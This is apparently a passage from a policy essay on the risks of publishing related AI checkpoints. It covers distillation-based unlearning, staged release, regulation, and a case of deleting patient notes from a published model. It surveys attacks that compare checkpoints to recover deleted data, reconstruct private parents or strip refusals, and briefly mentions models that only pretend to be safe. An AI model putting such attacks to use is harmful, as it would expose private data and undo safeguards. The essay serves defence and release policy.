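A developer will not normally have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an approximately unlearned model as the teacher and distilled it into a randomly initialised student on the original pretraining text. The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Their resistance depended on how well the unlearning had worked on the teacher. In an arithmetic test, one unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy at multiplication and division, and its student relearned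 them faster than students of better-suppressed teachers.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper variant, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1, the model is completely random. The developer then repairs the damage by distilling from an undamaged copy of the unlearned model. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

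The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

### Is this just data filtering?

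In a comment on the researchers' forum post, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Fabien raised two objections. First, an unlearned teacher may do little more than produce noise on harmful text and behave normally elsewhere, in which case distilling from it would resemble filtering the data with a classifier, and a classifier might take less computation to train. Second, getting halfway from ordinary unlearning to the resistance of a filtered model took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch, and he had hoped for nearly full resistance at 1%.

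The researchers replied that filtering the text does not stop a teacher that still has the information from passing it on through its probabilities. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and wants a model to forget one of them. A harmless sentence that names the other city passes the filter. But the teacher gives both cities a high probability where the name appears, so the student learns about both. Applying unlearning to the teacher first should prevent this. Fabien doubted that this would work for every unlearning method, and the researchers had not tested the question directly.

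In one experiment, they made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a fresh student, but the student still relearned the skill easily. They say filtering the data would have prevented this. Even the filtered arithmetic model reached about 50% accuracy on the removed skills under their strongest attack, so a model that matches it can still relearn those skills, only slowly.

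### What a fresh start breaks

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the researchers links the result to subliminal learning. He suggests that a fresh student should learn the teacher's visible behaviour without its hidden traits, because the two do not share starting weights. He thinks this might even help with a model that only pretends to be safe, though he calls his explanation speculative. The bear experiments are a reason for caution, because a preference passed between unrelated models through output probabilities, which Lee and colleagues also use for distillation. However, those students had already been pretrained, so the results may not apply to a student that starts from random weights.

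Training the student from a fresh initialization should protect better against attacks that use the weights themselves. Once the student's units are arranged differently from its teacher's, subtracting one model's weights from the other's no longer isolates the unlearning edit, and a weight difference taken from another pair of models no longer fits. The difference between student and teacher is also unlikely to have the low rank that Spectral DeTuning needs. UNDO probably gives less of this protection because its student starts with a scaled-down copy of the old weights.

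Attacks that compare the models' outputs would still work. Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on nearly everything except the removed material, and the extraction attack by Wu and colleagues exploits that kind of contrast. If the original model is public, a well-distilled student could make the deleted text easier to recover.

A developer could also avoid giving outsiders a related student by keeping the restricted model's base private and publishing a model of similar ability trained separately from scratch. This should greatly weaken transfer through unrelated text, but outsiders could still distill the restricted model's answers on the subject they care about.

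## What release policy should account for

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. In November OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size.

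GPT-2's release was the best-known early example of staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step and makes a decision before each step. Each stage also made another related checkpoint public. By the end, anyone looking for memorised training text could query four models and pool the results. Recent plans mostly widen access to a single model, which is safer in this respect.

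### Staging access instead of sizes

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in a 2024 report on open weights that releasing a model in stages allows time for safety research and for risks to appear while access is still limited. The agency quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

In July 2026, after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the AI company Thinking Machines published a more detailed plan in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A release could begin with a small group of users querying the model through an interface, widen to monitored access for everyone, and end with published weights. In between, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's computers, where the company can watch for misuse and revoke access. The company can also stop before publishing the weights.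 Thinking Machines doesn't specify what evidence should justify each step. It presents the stages as a general approach and doesn't say that Inkling went through them.

The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account relies on Z.AI's own announcement, and Z.AI co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework does not report what the partners found or whether the model changed between stages.

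If the first testers find personal data in a model, the developer can correct the model and retire the flawed checkpoint before outsiders have any weights to compare. This is the best argument for staging access to reduce joint risk.

Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation for 16 open-weight models. Ten were the most-downloaded language models from different organisations in 2025, and six were image or video generators, most of them known for their use in deepfakes. Staging may be rare, but the researchers warn that a developer may have used a technique without mentioning it. Their survey also predates both Inkling and GLM-5.3.

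Split deployment is an intermediate option in which users run most of the network themselves while the developer keeps some layers on its own servers. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion. Nobody knows how much harder this gets as the model or the private share grows, so a developer should not assume that withholding a few layers will stop attackers from obtaining the whole model.

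### What the rules count as one model

Casper and colleagues count versions of a model that share one document, such as the sizes of Qwen3, as a single model. That is reasonable in a survey of documents, but in a safety assessment it could mean that nobody considers what an attacker could do with two of the versions together.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, anything the original developer does to a model after its large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, even if the model is already on the market. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only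 if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification.

Under this rule, a base model, its chat version and an approximately unlearned version count as one model. A version retrained from scratch would presumably count as a new model, because it starts with another large pretraining run. Joint risk exists on both sides of this boundary, because approximate unlearning and retraining can each expose the deleted text. The compute threshold doesn't help much either, because subtracting one checkpoint from another takes almost no compute.

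One advantage of the lifecycle rule is that a regulator that wanted a joint test would at least know which developer to ask. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that duties last through later modifications, so one developer stays responsible for the whole series.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers of the most capable models can sign, including evaluation by independent outsiders. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a similar exception for publishing summaries of safety documents.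 The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) includes a section on similarly safe models in its template for company safety frameworks.

These exemptions spare developers from repeating expensive tests after every minor update. But showing that two models are equally safe individually does not show that it is safe to publish both, because similar models can be the most revealing ones to compare. A model and its corrected successor might get nearly the same score on every benchmark, and the few differences between them would point to what the developer removed. The Code is mainly about large-scale harms, so even without the exemptions it may not cover the exposure of one person's records.

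California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage risks and to publish a report with each new model or substantially modified version. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that government rules on the most serious kinds of misuse have mostly required transparency rather than particular technical measures. A report on each version might not reveal a risk that arises only when someone has two versions.

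Companies' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Zhang describes these frameworks as if-then commitments: the company applies certain safeguards if a model's tested capabilities cross a threshold. If nobody tests a pair of checkpoints together, their combined capabilities can't trigger those safeguards.

Tse and colleagues' framework comes closest to covering joint risk. They want developers to assess the many versions that outsiders could make from a model, including by merging it with others. They also recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A merging test could catch some joint risks if the other model were related, but the framework doesn't require it to be. None of the rules and frameworks described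 here appears to require developers to test related checkpoints together.

### When public models make a new one more dangerous

Many of these assessments depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. For open weights, NTIA counts only the risk that future models pose beyond that of models already widely available. Thinking Machines applied this idea to Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests of dangerous skills and misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that neither was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

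Comparing a new model side by side with existing ones can understate the risk of releasing it, because an attacker can use the models together. Suppose an old public model lets attackers succeed at some harmful task 10% of the time, the new model alone also gives 10%, and the two together give 30%. Releasing the new model adds 20 percentage points, but a side-by-side comparison would show no added risk. In the earlier notation, the developer should calculate V(P, B) − V(P), where P is everything already public, instead of V(B) − V(P).

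NTIA's definition does not exclude the extra risk from releasing related checkpoints, so the problem is mostly in how developers measure it. A joint test would probably not have changed the release decision for Inkling. The two models are different sizes, so nobody can subtract one's weights from the other's, and fine-tuning can already remove their refusals. An attacker might still gain a little by pooling memorised text from both.

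Comparing each new model with the latest public one can also let risk build up. If each release may exceed the best public model by 3 points on a test of some dangerous skill, ten releases can add 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way, and Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing the release threshold. Developers could also compare every new model with what was public on one fixed date. NTIA similarly says that the existence of unsafe open models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

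The number of combinations grows faster than the number of checkpoints. Ten related checkpoints form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A developer can control the number of combinations within its own model family, but other people's fine-tuned versions add more, and no developer can track all of those versions.

### Two products that share a checkpoint

Product names don't reliably show how many checkpoints exist. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

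Even if an outsider could get both sets of weights, subtracting one from the other would therefore give zero. Users can compare the models' answers, and a difference between them is evidence about the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the pair, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

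The same blog post says that a classifier in the original Fable 5 had been passing some of the hardest tasks to another model, Opus 4.8. Someone comparing Fable's answers with Mythos's might therefore sometimes have been comparing two different checkpoints, without knowing which answers came from which.

The joint risk from these two products is probably close to zero, because anyone with access to Mythos already has the more permissive version. Comparing successive versions, such as 5.1 and 5.2, is more likely to reveal a change in training. But an outsider with access only to text would mostly find broad changes in behaviour. Most attacks that recover deleted text or private weights need more access.

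### A procedure for related checkpoints

The experiments on joint risk suggest a way to assess a new release. It is an inference from those results, and no developer is known to have tried it:

1. List every relative of the new checkpoint that is public, leaked or planned.
2. Test the new checkpoint together with each relative.
3. Compare the results with the single-checkpoint baseline.
4. Consider which later releases this one would make unsafe.

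The list of related models should include the public model the developer started from, snapshots from training, retired versions that people may have saved, and popular versions that outsiders have fine-tuned. It should also include models available only through an interface, and note what the interface returns. Planned models belong on the list because the developer can still change them.

Testing everything against everything would be hopeless for a family like Deep Ignorance. The relationship between two checkpoints usually suggests which attack to try:

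| Relationship | Joint test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The new version lacks some of the old one's data | Try to recover or identify the missing data using both | The old version, plus any public model it came from |
| Several LoRA versions share a private parent | Try to reconstruct the parent using all of them | The version closest to the parent |
| A strong filtered model has a weaker relative with the missing knowledge | Try to transfer the knowledge through weights or outputs | Teaching the strong model from documents an attacker could obtain |
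| A restricted model has a public base | Train the base on the restricted model's unrelated answers | Ordinary distillation into any capable model |

Testing pairs alone would miss some attacks. For example, parent recovery can fail with any two LoRA versions but succeed with three. The developer also has to test the new checkpoint with several relatives at once whenever a known attack can use them.

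The baseline attack should get the same budget and number of attempts as the joint one. Specifying the attacker in advance also helps. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A criminal with a laptop and a month might not be able to fine-tune a huge model but could easily compare two small ones. Joint risk could therefore be high for this attacker and negligible for a government.

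Step 4 is the easiest to overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet. Publishing a base model gives outsiders a close relative of every restricted model the developer later builds on it. Publishing two LoRA versions of a private model may make the third one dangerous. Publishing an early training snapshot may help someone reconstruct what the developer later subtracts from the finished model. In each case, the first release might pass every test at the time, but the developer would later have to withhold something useful because of it.

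There's no obvious threshold at which joint risk should stop a release. A small increase in the risk of a rare harm may be worth accepting for a useful model. But the developer should at least estimate the joint risk and record what it tested, so that it can repeat the tests when somebody publishes a better attack.

### Deleting personal data from a published model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public base model on clinical notes that it wrongly believes to be anonymous, and publishes the weights. It then has to delete the notes of a thousand patients, so it retrains the model without them and must decide whether to publish the corrected version.

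The related models are the public base, the flawed model, any versions others have built from it, and the corrected model. Thousands of people may have downloaded the flawed model, so the company should assume an attacker has a copy.

At the rates Wu and colleagues measured on artificial medical notes, the flawed model alone would expose 140 of the thousand patients to an attacker who knew their names and the dates in their notes. Publishing the correction would expose another 70. These figures come from a small experiment, so the company would need to measure the rates for its own models.

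Those rates don't account for what an attacker could already learn by comparing the flawed model with the public base. If that comparison recovers 200 notes, the corrected version adds only ten, and the case for withholding it is weak. But if the comparison recovers no more than 140, releasing the corrected version causes most of the additional damage.

Whatever the tests show, the company should take down the flawed model at once, because it exposes patients on its own. Copies will remain, but fewer people will get one. Choosing a replacement is harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests replacing a harmful model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. That works well if the problem is a dangerous skill, but in this case the replacement could help an attacker find out what was removed.

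The company has at least four options:

| Option | Benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publish no replacement | Gives attackers nothing new | Users may keep running the flawed model |
| Publish the corrected weights | Gives users a model without the deleted notes | Lets anyone with the old model compare the two |
| Offer the corrected model through a text-only interface | Makes comparison much harder | Users can't run it privately or customise it freely |
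| Publish a version trained on none of the notes | Does not single out the patients who asked for deletion | The model may be worse at clinical work |

With the last option, a model trained on none of the notes, an attacker should learn little more than they could from the public base model. Comparing it with the flawed model might still reveal something about the clinical notes as a whole, but the attacker could already learn much the same by comparing the flawed model with the public base. The company could fine-tune this version on invented notes, or on notes from patients who have agreed to their publication, but it would need to test the result again.

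The company would do best to choose one of the last two options, unless the tests found almost no gain from having both versions. Which of the two is better depends on the users. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company needs weights it can run itself, so the text-only interface would be useless to it.

Combining several deletion requests into one update might make each deleted record harder to detect. Deleting ten records together did so in one early experiment, but the protection was partial. The first patients to request deletion would also have to wait, which data-protection law may not allow.

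A staged release might have avoided much of this difficulty by revealing the problem before anyone had the weights. Training with differential privacy could also have helped, though it would have reduced accuracy.

### What the precautions cost

Withholding one checkpoint of a pair is the most reliable precaution, provided that nobody leaks or reconstructs it. But withholding it also prevents outsiders from checking what changed between versions, so the public would have to take a developer's word that it had removed a backdoor or private data.

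A policy that discouraged the release of suites of related checkpoints would considerably harm research and make future risks harder to understand. Much of what is known about joint risk depends on suites such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Pythia has models in eight sizes, trained on the same public text in the same order, with 154 snapshots of each. OLMo includes its training data and code as well as snapshots. Researchers used OLMo's snapshots to find out when a weight difference transfers from one version to another, and used both suites to help determine how close two models must be for subliminal learning to occur.

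These suites also pose little joint risk. Their training text is available to download, so an attacker has no need to recover it from the snapshots. The models are weaker than many others that are already public, so they add little to the dangerous capabilities already available. The risk would be greater if a company published 154 snapshots of a model trained on customers' emails, because an attacker couldn't simply download those emails.

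Limiting access to output probabilities is less disruptive for users and makes many comparisons between checkpoints harder. But it also removes one of the easiest ways for customers to notice that a provider has changed its model without telling them, and it doesn't help once the weights are public.

Training a new model from fresh weights takes far more compute than editing an existing one and doesn't stop attackers from comparing outputs. It therefore makes more sense for protecting a private parent model than for handling a deletion request.

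Giving auditors private access to a withheld checkpoint preserves some of the benefit the public would lose. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and training-data filtering the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. An auditor with both versions can look for backdoors and weakened refusals that tests of one version might miss. The auditor could work on the developer's computers, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the withheld checkpoint. But the developer chooses who gets access. A student with an unusual idea can download OLMo but might never get access to a frontier lab's checkpoints, so audits can't fully replace open suites.

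### The cases for openness and for caution

Advocates of openness can point out that almost all the demonstrated joint risks are modest, and that attackers can often do nearly as well with one model. Refusals are easy to remove from a single open model, and steering with a pair added little. Open weights also have benefits that are already visible, which Tse and colleagues list as independent scrutiny, reproducible research, private use on local computers and less concentration of power. Defenders can compare checkpoints too, and the method that best detected backdoors needed two of them.

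A rule requiring joint testing might penalize developers for being open. A developer that publishes its data, code and 154 snapshots could face thousands of tests, while one that publishes a single opaque model would face no joint tests, even though the first has given researchers far more to check. Small academic groups would be the first to stop publishing such suites. This is a good reason to make any requirement depend on the stakes and to exempt suites of weak models trained on public data.

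One reason for caution is that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw an open one. A published pair of checkpoints remains exposed to any attack invented afterwards. People who shared LoRA versions of Stable Diffusion before 2024 had little reason to consider that someone might use them to recover the parent model. That parent was already public, but the next family's parent might not be. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

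Joint risk may also grow as safeguards for single models improve, because older related checkpoints could become the easiest way around those safeguards. Delaying the release of a second checkpoint by a few months often does little harm by comparison, especially if trusted researchers can use it in the meantime.

Caution seems clearly right when two checkpoints differ only in the private data they were trained on, because the people at risk gain little from the release and had no say in it. Open release seems right for research suites built from public text. The difficult cases are families of highly capable models that lack some dangerous knowledge, where nobody has measured how much a related checkpoint would help someone add it. Developers of such models already spend heavily on testing each one, so testing the most plausible combinations before release would add relatively little to their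 costs.
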